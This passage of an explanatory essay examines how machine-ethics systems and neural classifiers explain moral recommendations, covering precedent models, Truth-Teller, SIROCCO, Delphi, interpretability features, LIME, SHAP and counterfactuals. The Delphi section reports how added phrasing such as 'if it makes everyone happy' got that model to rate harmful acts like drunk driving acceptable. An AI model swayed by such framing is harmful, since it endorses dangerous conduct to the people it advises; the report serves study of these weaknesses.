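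Horty's other model records a reason with each precedent, meaning the factors on which the decision-maker relied. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as the special case in which that reason includes every factor on the winning side. Suppose P1's doctors recorded danger alone as their reason for trying again. They have then put danger ahead of burden, and later teams must do the same to be consistent, even when there is no doubt. P1 now settles four kinds of patient instead of two, and the two additions are people in danger who understand exactly what they are refusing. The hospital's policy on informed refusal has changed because of the recorded reason, which staff can read in the file.

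### Truth-Teller's comparison of two dilemmas

Factors in these models are either present or absent. Truth-Teller, a program for comparing dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, also tried to judge how strongly a reason applies. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) illustrates this with two dilemmas. Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell his client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, a little league baseball coach, discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore it.

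People enter each story as a network of actors, relationships, possible actions and reasons for those actions. The program uses a taxonomy of about 80 relationships and a hierarchy of reasons with fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm at the top. It then works through four phases.

**Alignment** matches the reasons in the two cases. In one, Victor should disclose his inexperience, and in the other, Terry should uphold the rules of the game. Both reasons fall under fairness in the hierarchy, so the program pairs them at that level. Terry's wish to set the children an example of honesty matches no reason in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a distinction.

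**Qualification** labels each reason with whatever affects its weight. Victor's duty to disclose gets "high trust" and "high duty" because he is a professional adviser dealing with a client. Terry owes fairness to the players on other teams, but that relationship has only average trust and duty. Both reasons are altruistic, rest on an ethical principle, and have average criticality, a measure of how serious the consequences are.

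The program compares two reasons with a fixed test. Reason X is stronger than reason Y if X has higher criticality, or if X is stronger on at least one of four qualifiers (trust, duty, altruism and principle) and weaker on none. Victor's reason is stronger because it rates higher on trust and duty and the same on everything else. Like Horty's model, the comparison of qualifiers avoids trading one consideration against another. Read literally, though, the test is flawed because it makes each reason stronger than the other when X has more trust, Y has higher criticality and everything else is equal.

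**Marshalling** selects the similarities and differences worth presenting. The program first classifies the comparison as one of five types. Victor and Terry have similar dilemmas, since each has a fairness reason to speak and would benefit from staying silent. In another example, a murderer asks a man called Josh where his ex-wife lives. Because lives are at stake in Josh's dilemma but not in Victor's, the program classes the two as hard to compare and doesn't argue their relative merits.

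**Interpretation** turns the selected material into English. The text on Victor and Terry first explains that telling the truth has better support in Victor's case because of the trust between lawyer and client. It then gives reasons why truth-telling has better support in Terry's case. Terry has the children to consider, the competitive advantage from keeping quiet is probably small, and his motives for honesty are principled and unselfish, while Victor might tell the truth partly to win goodwill that benefits him later.

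Truth-Teller compares the strength of the case for honesty in the two stories, but it draws no overall conclusion and doesn't recommend that either man speak up. A user who wanted a recommendation would need a stored case with a known answer and would have to draw the conclusion herself. McLaren and Ashley saw the program as one part of a longer procedure from medical ethics, in which a person finds, for each option, a case where that option is clearly right, and then asks which case the problem resembles more.

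Five professional ethicists graded the program's comparisons of 20 randomly chosen pairs of cases. They scored each from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. McLaren and Ashley mixed in two texts by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor, and didn't tell the graders which texts were which.

| Mean score out of 10 | Truth-Teller (20 texts) | Humans (2 texts) |
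|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Completeness | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Context sensitivity | 6.1 | 7.8 |

One of the two human-written texts had the highest mean on all three measures. Two of the program's texts scored higher than the other human-written text on all three. When the ethicists graded a set of five comparisons that all involved Victor, the scores rose to 6.7, 6.9 and 7.0, perhaps because the graders could see the program adjusting to each new case compared with Victor.

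McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that two human texts are far too few for a comparison. The people and the program also wrote about different pairs of cases, and one of the graders, Carson Strong, had proposed the procedure from medical ethics. The result supports only the claim that ethicists found most of the output reasonable. It doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful to the program's reasoning, but that matters less here than it would elsewhere, because the program writes its sentences directly from the matches and labels it has computed.

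The graders' criticisms are more informative than their scores. Several complained that the program never considered what would change if the facts were different. Several also doubted its abstract matches, and one ethicist questioned whether "producing benefit" was a meaningful link between Victor's professional status and his financial gain. That objection is to the hierarchy of reasons, which a person wrote, and the ethicist could raise it because the program's text spelled out the match.

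### SIROCCO and the engineers' code

Truth-Teller compares two cases that someone gives it. A system that advises people in practice has to find the relevant cases itself, and may also need to find the relevant principles. Professional engineers have many of both. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States says its Board of Ethical Review has published more than 650 opinions since 1954 on how the engineering code applies to particular situations.

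The code's provisions are broad. One requires engineers to hold public safety paramount but does not list what that involves at a particular building site. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) argues that principles this abstract do not lend themselves to formal deduction. MedEthEx could apply a logical formula to refusals of treatment only because people had already reduced each patient's case to a few small numbers.

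Bruce McLaren's program SIROCCO takes the meaning of a principle from the cases in which experts have applied it. When the board explains an opinion, it often ties a provision of the code to specific facts. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, calls the accumulated links an extensional definition, meaning a definition by examples. Given a new case, SIROCCO retrieves provisions and past cases likely to be relevant, and an engineer or student then does the analysis.

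McLaren tested whether those links help by comparing SIROCCO with an otherwise identical version that lacked them. The full version was better at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant. It also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the cases, but this is weaker evidence that the links help, because SIROCCO differs from a text search in many other ways.

SIROCCO also represented the order of events, which can matter a great deal in ethics. An engineer who warns a client before a wall collapses is in a different position from one who mentions the problem afterwards. McLaren and Ashley (2011), in *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?*, tested whether this information improved the retrieval of relevant norms and cases, and the results were negative. A reader may still want the timeline to judge a retrieved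 case.

SIROCCO needed people to translate each story into a form the program could process. In *ProEthica*, Rauch and Weber (2026) describe a successor of the same name that gives much of this work to a language model, a neural network trained to produce text. The model extracts nine kinds of component, including roles, obligations and events, and formal definitions restrict what it can put under each heading. It extracted more than 130 items from a board opinion about an engineer who used AI without checking its output. In the published example, the user edited five definitions, approved three new categories and adjusted one causal chain.

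*A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, a study of the same approach, found that it recovered the precedents boards had cited at higher rates than a baseline that compared numerical summaries of the text. Engineering-trained evaluators judged all five of its ways of presenting a case helpful. Both findings concern relevance and usefulness, so a system that retrieves the wrong precedent still scores well if the board cited it. The new design also starts with a black box. The retrieved opinion is still readable, but a network produced the description that led to it, and the user has to catch mistakes in that description among a hundred or more entries.

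### A clear argument from a bad precedent

Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon (2025), in *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning*, credit the approach with a "naturally interpretable structure" that resembles human decision-making. They also warn that it generalizes poorly and that the case base needs careful maintenance. A deeper problem is that the doctor can read the retrieved case, but the printout doesn't explain the several decisions people made beforehand, on which the retrieval depends.

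Someone chose h, d and b as the features to record. The hospital's list omits how many times the staff have already asked, so a patient on her fourth conversation this week looks the same as one on her first. A lawyer could distinguish P1 on that ground, but the program cannot. GenEth would detect such a gap only if experts gave opposite verdicts on two patients with identical records.

Someone also decided which side each factor favors. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes particularism, the view that moral principles are only rules of thumb and each situation needs its own evaluation. Horty's constraint would worry a particularist, even though it relies on cases, because it assumes that a factor always favors the same side. Burden normally favors accepting a refusal. But if the patient refuses because she thinks nothing can ease the side effects, a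 heavier burden may be a stronger reason to go back and tell her about the drugs that can. In her case *b* favors the other side, and the *a fortiori* argument fails without any visible error.

A precedent may itself have been decided for a poor reason. Suppose P2's doctors accepted the refusal because the ward was short-staffed and nobody had time for another conversation. The case base records only {d, b} and "accept". Whenever a later refusal may be uninformed, the treatment is burdensome and no serious harm is likely, the program can print a short, accurate explanation that the hospital accepted the refusal of a patient with the same factors. A doctor would easily understand this explanation, but it does very little to justify the recommendation.

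The retain step makes this worse. If ten doctors follow the recommendation and the system stores each result, the case base will hold eleven patients with these factors whose refusals the hospital accepted. Those eleven cases look like settled practice, although ten of the decisions copied the one made on a busy night.

A court might have to follow P2 anyway. In many legal systems a past decision has authority because a court made it, and people make plans expecting judges to treat like cases alike. Patients also have a claim to equal treatment, but it is hard to see how that could oblige a hospital to repeat a mistake with later patients. In clinical ethics a precedent is at best evidence of the right answer, and the strength of that evidence depends on the earlier team's reasons. Techniques that work well in law are therefore somewhat less useful in clinical ethics.

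Defenders of case-based systems can reply that all of these choices are open to inspection. The list of factors fits on a page, and anyone can object that it lacks a column for repeated conversations. The weights are three labeled numbers, and a skeptical doctor can swap two of them and see which patients get a different answer. The ethicist who disliked the link between status and money could name the node in the hierarchy to change. McLaren and Ashley published Truth-Teller's test for stronger reasons, so anyone who reads it can find the flaw.

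The reply is strongest for the precedents. P2 has a date and a team, so someone can ask the doctors what happened. The hospital can also work out exactly how much depends on P2. Deleting it and its ten copies frees two of the eight kinds of patient, {d, b} and {b}, and does not affect the other six. If the hospital still has P0 on file, {b} remains settled. Staff can then find and review every "accept" decision that relied on P2.

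Having these ways to check its recommendations is a real advantage over a system that has none, but somebody has to use them. Reviewing eight kinds of patient takes an afternoon, while reviewing the million stored cases imagined earlier would take years. A patient's family, who have the most reason to object, may never see P2's file, because it holds another patient's medical history. Even a doctor with full access will find only three letters and a verdict, with no record that the ward was short of staff. The engineers' board publishes its reasoning with each opinion, and a hospital that wants its staff to catch a bad precedent would similarly have to store the team's reasoning with each decision.

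## Neural classifiers: why visible weights are not reasons

A neural classifier stores numbers instead of rules or past patients, and a hospital that owns the program can print every one of them. The network below is invented, and small enough to work through by hand. From h, d and b it computes two intermediate values, or units, and then a score:

z1 = max(0, 1.2h − 0.7d + 0.4b)

z2 = max(0, −0.5h + 1.1d − 0.9b)

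score = 1.5 z1 + 1.8 z2 − 1

The max replaces any negative sum with zero. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score into a probability of "try again". A score above zero gives a probability above one half, so the system recommends another attempt.

For this patient (h=1, d=1, b=0), z1 is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 and z2 is −0.5 + 1.1 = 0.6. The score is 0.75 + 1.08 − 1 = 0.83, which gives a probability of about 0.70, so the output is "try again".

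None of these lines gives the doctor anything to tell the patient's family. "z2 is 0.6" is a step in a sum, not a claim about the patient that someone could dispute, such as "the refusal may be uninformed." The weights don't help much either, since burden has a weight of 0.4 in one unit and −0.9 in the other.

### Burden on the wrong side

There are only eight possible patients, so we can see everything the network does. The last column repeats the outcomes that the hospital's two precedents, P1 and P2, forced under Horty's result model.

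| Factors present | z1 | z2 | Score | Probability of "try again" | Precedents force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h, d, b | 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.59 | Try again |
| h, d | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.70 | Try again |
| d, b | 0 | 0.2 | −0.64 | 0.35 | Accept |
| b | 0.4 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.40 | Accept |
| h, b | 1.6 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.80 | Nothing |
| h | 1.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.69 | Nothing |
| d | 0 | 1.1 | 0.98 | 0.73 | Nothing |
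| none | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.27 | Nothing |

The network agrees with the precedents on all four kinds of patient that they settle, so a hospital that tested it only on those would find no mistakes. Yet it gives its highest probability to a patient who is in serious danger, fully understands this and refuses a burdensome treatment. Her score would be 0.80 if the treatment were mild, but the burden raises it to 1.40, even though burden is supposed to favor accepting her refusal.

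The network's score rises with added burden only for patients whose refusals are informed. A particularist therefore can't defend the rise by pointing to a patient who refuses because she mistakenly thinks nothing can ease the side effects. Her mistake makes her refusal doubtful, and whenever there is doubt, the score falls as burden is added.

Danger and doubt also have unexpected effects. If the patient's family proved that she understood everything, her probability would fall only from 0.70 to 0.69. If she turned out to be in no danger, it would rise to 0.73. Neither change alone would alter the recommendation to "try again", but both together would reverse it. A doctor who told the family "we are asking again because she is in serious danger" would be giving a good reason, but on these numbers the danger slightly lowered the score.

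The size of a weight is also not meaningful by itself. If we double the three weights inside z1 and halve the 1.5 that multiplies it, every score in the table stays the same. The weight on burden in that unit rises from 0.4 to 0.8, but the hospital's policy towards burdened patients does not change.

### How training sets the weights

In a real network, a training program rather than a person sets weights like 1.2. People supply examples with the correct outputs, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on them. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual measure of error for a network that learns moral verdicts. The measure adds up, over all the examples, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct verdict. A probability of 1 adds nothing, 0.20 adds about 1.6,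 and 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The training program calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. It then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error, by an amount proportional to that effect, and repeats this many times over many examples.

Suppose the hospital's ethics committee reviews the patient with h and b and rules that the doctors should accept her refusal because she understood the danger. The hospital adds her case to the training examples with the label "accept". With a step size of 0.1, a single training step on her case makes these changes:

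- the weight on danger in z1 falls from 1.20 to 1.08
- the weight on burden in z1 falls from 0.40 to 0.28
- the multiplier of z1 falls from 1.50 to 1.37
- the constant falls from −1.00 to −1.08

The training step moves her probability of "try again" in the right direction, from 0.80 to 0.69. But the committee based its decision on her understanding, and the step left the weights on doubt unchanged. Her d was 0, so the weight on it in z1 didn't affect her score, and z2 was zero anyway. The label contained the committee's verdict but not its reason, and the step reduced the weights on danger and burden by equal amounts.

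The step also lowers the original patient's probability from 0.70 to 0.63. Nobody has reconsidered her case, but her probability depends on the same weights as the other patient's. GenEth, which learns ethical principles from experts' verdicts, can show a user which cases led to a clause. A neural network's weight, however, is the total of many small adjustments made for different examples, and ordinary training does not record how much each example contributed.

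Training on enough varied examples might well produce weights that respond sensibly to understanding, but the error measure can't guarantee this because it depends only on the verdicts. Two networks that give the same verdicts have the same error, even if only one reaches them in a sensible way.

### Features that share units

Both units in the invented network respond to all three features, which computer scientists call a distributed representation. Unit z1 is largest for someone in danger who understands her situation and faces a burdensome treatment, and doctors have no word for that combination.

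Each feature can be drawn as an arrow, with its effect on the first sum as the horizontal distance and its effect on the second as the vertical. The arrow for doubt goes 0.7 to the left and 1.1 up, and the arrow for burden goes 0.4 to the right and 0.9 down. They point in almost opposite directions, more than 170 degrees apart, so adding burden shifts the two sums in nearly the same direction as removing doubt, which makes little sense medically.

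Two units have room for only two arrows at right angles, but a network can represent more features than it has units by letting the arrows overlap, which is called superposition. Suppose three features have arrows 120 degrees apart, and a later step reads each feature by measuring how far the units' values extend along its arrow. If only the first feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5. The max then turns the negative readings into zeros, so all three are correct. If the first two features are present together, they interfere with each other and both readings fall to 0.5.

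Sharing units between features works well when the features seldom occur together. A network that reads hospital records might have one feature for kidney stones and another for religious objections to blood transfusion, and few records would contain both. Sharing lets the network make more distinctions with the same number of units, but it causes occasional errors. It also means that someone who inspects the units one at a time will find each one active for several unrelated things.

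This is harder to untangle in larger networks, because each of their many layers combines the mixtures from the one before. The table of eight patients was possible only because there were three yes/no inputs. With twenty, it would need more than a million rows, and a complete table is impossible if the input is ordinary English.

### Guarini's map of moral cases

The philosopher Marcello Guarini built a network small enough to study closely but too big to understand by reading its weights. His Moral Case Classifier has 8 input units, 24 hidden units (the counterparts of z1 and z2), 24 context units and 1 output unit. In each case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. The descriptions draw on six motives and eight consequences, such as acting in self-defense or saving many innocent lives.

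The network receives a case one phrase at a time. After each phrase, it copies the values of the hidden units to the context units, which feed them back in with the next phrase and so act as short-term memory. Guarini trained it to output 1 for permissible cases and −1 for impermissible ones, using 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. He found that training worked much better when he supplied a verdict on each part of a case as it came in than when he waited until the end. Some networks could not learn at all when the verdict came only at the end.

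To see how the network had organized the cases, Guarini treated each case's 24 hidden values as a point in 24-dimensional space. He then used principal component analysis, which rotates the axes so that the first lies along the direction in which the points vary most, the second along the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. He drew the first 14 components in one picture, with each case shown as a cone whose position, size, tilt and colors represented its values.

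The first component clearly separated permissible from impermissible cases. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defense, relief of extreme suffering and escape from an imposed burden moved it towards the permissible end. The fifth component is harder to label. Among the permissible cases, it was high for those with self-defense, relief of extreme suffering, escape from a burden or many lives saved.

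The network formed this map as a by-product of learning the verdicts, although nobody had told it which cases were alike. Guarini thinks people may pick up a sense of moral similarity in the same way, since we don't teach children long lists of what resembles what.

His best example comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 article on abortion. In it, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who needs your kidneys and will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson compared this with pregnancy after rape, where one life has also become dependent on another by force. Some people reply that walking away from the violinist merely allows him to die, whereas abortion kills.

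Guarini trained his network to follow that distinction. Allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden was permissible, and killing someone for the same purpose was not. The network classified all 33 test cases of each kind this way. Guarini then measured distances in the hidden space using Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a point lies from the center of a cluster, adjusted for how widely the cluster spreads in each direction. Yet a case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

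Guarini's explanation is that escape from the burden outweighs killing in the weights leading to the hidden units, while killing outweighs escape in the weights leading to the output. Each feature pushes in the same direction in both sets of weights, and only their relative strength changes. He supported this by testing the features separately. The network classified "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible. When he kept the escape from a burden but replaced the verb with a blank signal that the network had never received, it classified the case as permissible.

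This account helps explain how two cases can seem alike to someone who judges them differently. It also provides a measure of similarity that nobody had to write down, which the case-based systems in the previous section lacked. It doesn't settle whether Thomson was right. Guarini suggests that a person with this mismatch might argue from the permissible cases to the permissibility of killing, but that person could equally decide that the resemblance is misleading. Guarini chose the training verdicts himself and takes no side on abortion. He also accepts that a different measure of distance could produce different neighbors.

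The map is also limited by its inputs. Guarini points out that rape and slavery share no feature in a surface description, although both violate a person's autonomy. A network without that concept would have no basis for grouping them. He doubts that retraining the network on every old case realistically models how people take in a new idea.

In an earlier article, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini asks how long and complicated a moral standard can be before people can no longer consciously reason with it. He calls standards within that limit "surveyable". Some accurate accounts of similarity may exceed it, but he argues that people could not use them to ask for and give reasons. A computer could still use them. He notes that one operating system has over 200 million lines of code, enough to fill about 1,000 printed volumes.

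The number of weights is only part of the problem. If each context unit feeds every hidden unit, the Moral Case Classifier has 792 weights, not counting any constants, and they would fit on two or three pages. A person could read them all and still learn very little about killing or self-defense. Guarini's findings came from the map and from altering the inputs.

### Delphi's verdicts

Delphi is a far larger system that accepts descriptions of everyday situations in plain English. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built it on a language model with 11 billion parameters and trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments, mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). Given a phrase such as "helping a friend", it returns a positive, neutral or negative class and a verdict of a few words, but no reasons.

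The design follows the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments about many cases and look for the patterns behind them. Jiang and colleagues preferred this to a list of principles because AI systems have trouble applying abstract rules when principles conflict, and because starting from other people's judgments reduces the influence of the researchers' own moral views.

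Delphi agreed with people's judgments 92.8% of the time on situations that were not in its training data. GPT-4, given no examples, agreed 79.5% of the time. Delphi judges killing a bear to be wrong, but changes this to "okay" if the purpose is to save a child, though not if it is to please one. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations in which added context could alter the verdict. Delphi's judgments moved in the same direction as people's every time, but matched the size of the change in only 74.5% of cases.

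That is hard to dismiss as memorized phrases, but some of Delphi's errors are also hard to reconcile with an understanding of the subject. Delphi rated "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, but rated both "mass genocide" and "mass genocide in the name of the greater good" as negative. A press report in the AI Incident Database gives similar examples from the public demonstration, where drunk driving was rated wrong but "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one" was rated fine. Adding "if it makes everyone happy" could get almost anything rated acceptable.

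Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi more systematically with 8,094 statements that different groups of people have various human rights. Delphi got 1.3% of them wrong, most often when the group was poor, homeless or lower class. When the statements said that people *should* have these rights, the error rate fell to 0.2%. Some of that difference is understandable, since "poor people have the right to own property" can be read as a description of how the world treats the poor. But a doctor who receives such a verdict cannot tell which reading produced it.

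The training labels have the same ambiguity. Talat and colleagues found that Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is health advice, and that its answers also mixed in religious rules and political opinions. A person can separate these by asking why the thing is bad. Delphi's training examples gave verdicts but did not include the reasons for them, as with the ethics committee's label in the invented case.

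Talat and colleagues add that such a system can at best imitate the views people held when they supplied its data. In their view, an average of existing opinions is no substitute for ethics, which people work out through argument and dissent. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of what people think and agree that it isn't ready to advise anyone. Talat and colleagues answer that a moral verdict is prescriptive whatever its makers intend. A hospital that showed a doctor Delphi's verdict would certainly be using it prescriptively.

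Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid version of Delphi to make it more consistent and easier to inspect. The hybrid rewords the situation, splits it into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It adds verdicts based on ten written principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". A solver then drops verdicts that conflict with the others, and the majority of the remaining verdicts determines the result. For "mass genocide for greater good", the result is negative.

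The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on a set of difficult, morally charged questions and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones. A user can see which verdicts went into the result and correct a rule she disagrees with, which is a clear improvement. But each of Delphi's verdicts is still computed from the same 11 billion parameters. The graph shows that Delphi rated "achieve a greater good" as positive, but not why. If Delphi made the same mistake about every rewording, its verdicts could still pass the solver's consistency check.

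### Finding features inside a trained network

Defenders of neural networks can object that if features are spread across units, the units and weights are the wrong things to read, and a better method might recover features that people recognize. Guarini's components were an early attempt, but there can be no more components than units, and a network that uses superposition represents more features than it has units.

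In a common newer method, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the values of the first network's units. The autoencoder learns to rebuild those values from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Researchers name a candidate feature based on the inputs that activate it. They can then turn the feature up or down inside the original network and check whether the output changes as the name suggests.

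Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a related method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one experiment, they gave their language model a pregnant patient's symptoms and asked it for one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The active features included some for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the description had not named. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested a different symptom. The test could have shown that the pre-eclampsia label was wrong, so the result is much better evidence than a plausible label alone or the model's own account of its reasoning.

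This is close to what a doctor would want from the trace of a diagnosis. But Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and cautioned that even these successes captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. A hospital would need explanations for the other cases too. The figure describes one method applied to one model, and there is no obvious reason why it couldn't improve.

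A feature's name also needs more support than a few good examples. Suppose researchers find a feature in the hospital's classifier that is active for doubtful refusals and call it "doubt". If most of those patients spoke the doctors' language poorly, the feature might instead respond to the interpreter's name in the record. Suppressing the feature would change the recommendation under either explanation, so the test would confirm that the feature affects the recommendation but not that its name is right. Someone would have to check whether the feature is also active for patients who speak the language poorly but understand the treatment well.

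Even a correct and complete set of features would explain only the model's output. In the pneumonia model, "asthma" was a clear feature, but inspecting the weights would not have revealed that asthmatic patients did well because they received more aggressive treatment.

Such an explanation is often valuable because it lets people object. The table for the invented network covers every patient the network could be given, which is more than any interpretability method has recovered from a large model. It shows a doctor that the network most strongly recommends pressing the patient who understands her danger and refuses a burdensome treatment, partly because the treatment is burdensome. This fully explains the recommendation and gives the doctor a good reason not to follow it.

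## Explanations computed after the output

A hospital with a larger network can change a few facts about one patient, run the network again and compare the scores, even though it can't tabulate the scores for every possible patient. Many post-hoc explanations summarize experiments of this kind, which don't require knowing what any weight means.

The invented network is useful for trying them out because four of its scores are enough to check most of the arithmetic. The scores are −1.00 with no features present, 0.80 with danger alone, 0.98 with doubt alone, and 0.83 for the current patient, who has both.

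The simplest experiment is to remove one feature at a time, but this can miss features that matter. Either danger or doubt is enough for "try again", so only removing both reverses the recommendation. Removing danger alone raises the patient's score by 0.15 and removing doubt alone lowers it by 0.03, so neither seems to matter when tested separately.

### LIME: a simple model around one patient

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple one. It works like this:

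1. Make altered copies of the input by switching off random selections of the features that are present.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the model's outputs, so that the copies with the most weight count most.

The coefficients in that sum are the explanation. The current patient has only two features to switch off, danger and doubt, so there are four possible copies. Suppose LIME uses each copy once and fits the scores (it normally fits probabilities). Ribeiro and colleagues' formula for the weights has a width setting, which here determines how much of its weight a copy loses for each feature switched off.

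| Share of weight kept per feature switched off | Coefficient of danger | Coefficient of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.825 | 1.005 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 1/10 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 1/20 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

If the share shrinks further, the coefficients approach −0.15 and 0.03, the effects we found by removing one feature at a time. So danger can count strongly for another attempt or slightly against it, depending on a setting the doctor will probably never see.

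No weighted sum fits all four scores. With equal weights, the fitted sum gives the current patient 1.32 instead of 0.83. With a share of 1/10, it nearly matches her score but predicts 0.61 for a patient with neither feature, whose real score is −1.00. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful simple model if the original model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user, which would help here.

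LIME is also limited by the features its explanations can use. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of image patches can explain. In the hospital, LIME only switches features off, so it never tries adding burden to the current patient's treatment, which would cut her score from 0.83 to 0.35.

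### SHAP: sharing out the score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. To apply them to a model, start from a baseline, add the patient's features one at a time and note how much each addition changes the score. The order matters, so repeat this for every order and take the average. With all features at 0 as the baseline, the invented patient gives:

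| Order of adding | Danger adds | Doubt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Danger, then doubt | 1.80 | 0.03 |
| Doubt, then danger | −0.15 | 1.98 |
| Average | 0.825 | 1.005 |

The averages sum to 1.83, the whole distance from −1.00 to 0.83. For n features, the value of feature i is

φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Twenty features have more than two quintillion orders, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

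Lundberg and Lee (2017) based the SHAP method on these values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that among explanations that give each feature a score and add the scores up, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The scores and the baseline sum to the model's output, missing features get zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They also worked out how to weight LIME's copies so that its coefficients become Shapley values. In this two-feature case equal weights achieve this, which is why the first row of the LIME table matches.

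That proof is a strong argument for dividing the score this way if the doctor needs the score divided. Suppose the patient's family proves that she understood everything. The score would fall only from 0.83 to 0.80. The family might expect the recommendation to change to "accept", because doubt has a Shapley value of 1.005 and subtracting that from 0.83 leaves a negative number. But the Shapley value is doubt's share of the score's distance from the baseline. Both calculations are correct, but the family wants to know what would happen if that one fact were different, and they can find that out by removing the feature.

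The all-zero baseline is also a choice. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over the possible values of the unknown features. If all eight kinds of patient are equally common, the average score is 0.29, and the current patient's SHAP values become 0.26 for danger, 0.08 for doubt and 0.20 for the absence of burden. Doubt had a larger value than danger with the all-zero baseline, but danger now has more than three times the value of doubt, even though the patient and the network are the same.

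This averaging over other patients can produce stranger results. In another invented model, every patient in danger scores 1. The others score 2 if there is doubt and −2 if there isn't, and all four combinations are equally common. For a patient with both danger and doubt, danger alone determines the score, yet her SHAP values are 0 for danger and 0.5 for doubt. Learning of the danger before the doubt raises her expected score by 0.5, learning of it after the doubt lowers it by 0.5, and SHAP averages the two changes to 0.

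*The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) explains how to construct such cases by adjusting the model's outputs in regions unrelated to the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives further examples, including continuous models. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) advises against the standard definition altogether, because nobody knows in advance when its scores will mislead. It describes "corrected" scores that keep Shapley's averaging but change the quantity averaged. Although 0 is the right average, a doctor who sees it next to "danger" will probably conclude that danger made no difference.

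### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a bank refused a loan to someone who earned £30,000 but would have granted it if they had earned £45,000. The applicant doesn't have to understand the model to use this explanation.

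To find one, a program leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input. It looks for a new input x′ that makes this quantity small:

λ × (model's output for x′ − desired output)² + distance from x to x′

The program gradually increases λ, which raises the penalty for missing the desired output, until the output is close enough. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. With this measure, the program tends to change only a few features.

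The choice of distance strongly affects the explanation. Researchers trained a small network to predict first-year law school grades from race, college grades and an entrance exam score, then searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. When they used an unscaled distance and restricted race to its two real values, one student needed a college grade average of 8.4 and another needed −1.6. With the scaled distance, the answers were realistic exam scores.

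For both black students in the published examples, the counterfactual raised the exam score and changed the student's race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, although their predictions came from the same network. A counterfactual is therefore evidence that the features it changes matter, but it doesn't show that the other features are irrelevant.

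### Which counterfactual should the patient hear?

No single change reverses the recommendation for the invented patient, but two pairs of changes do:

- no serious danger and no doubt (score −1.00)
- no serious danger and a burdensome treatment (score −0.64)

Each needs two changes, so we can't choose between them by counting changes. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) lists other common criteria, such as whether a person could make the change and whether the altered case is realistic. It finds no clear guidelines for individual measures beyond checking that the output changes.

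Most patients would find the first pair more useful, because the family can bring evidence that the patient understood and another doctor can reassess the danger. The second pair is absurd as advice, since nobody should make a treatment harder to bear so that the staff will stop asking. But if the patient already finds the treatment exhausting, the second pair gives her a reason to check the recorded burden, where she would find b=0.

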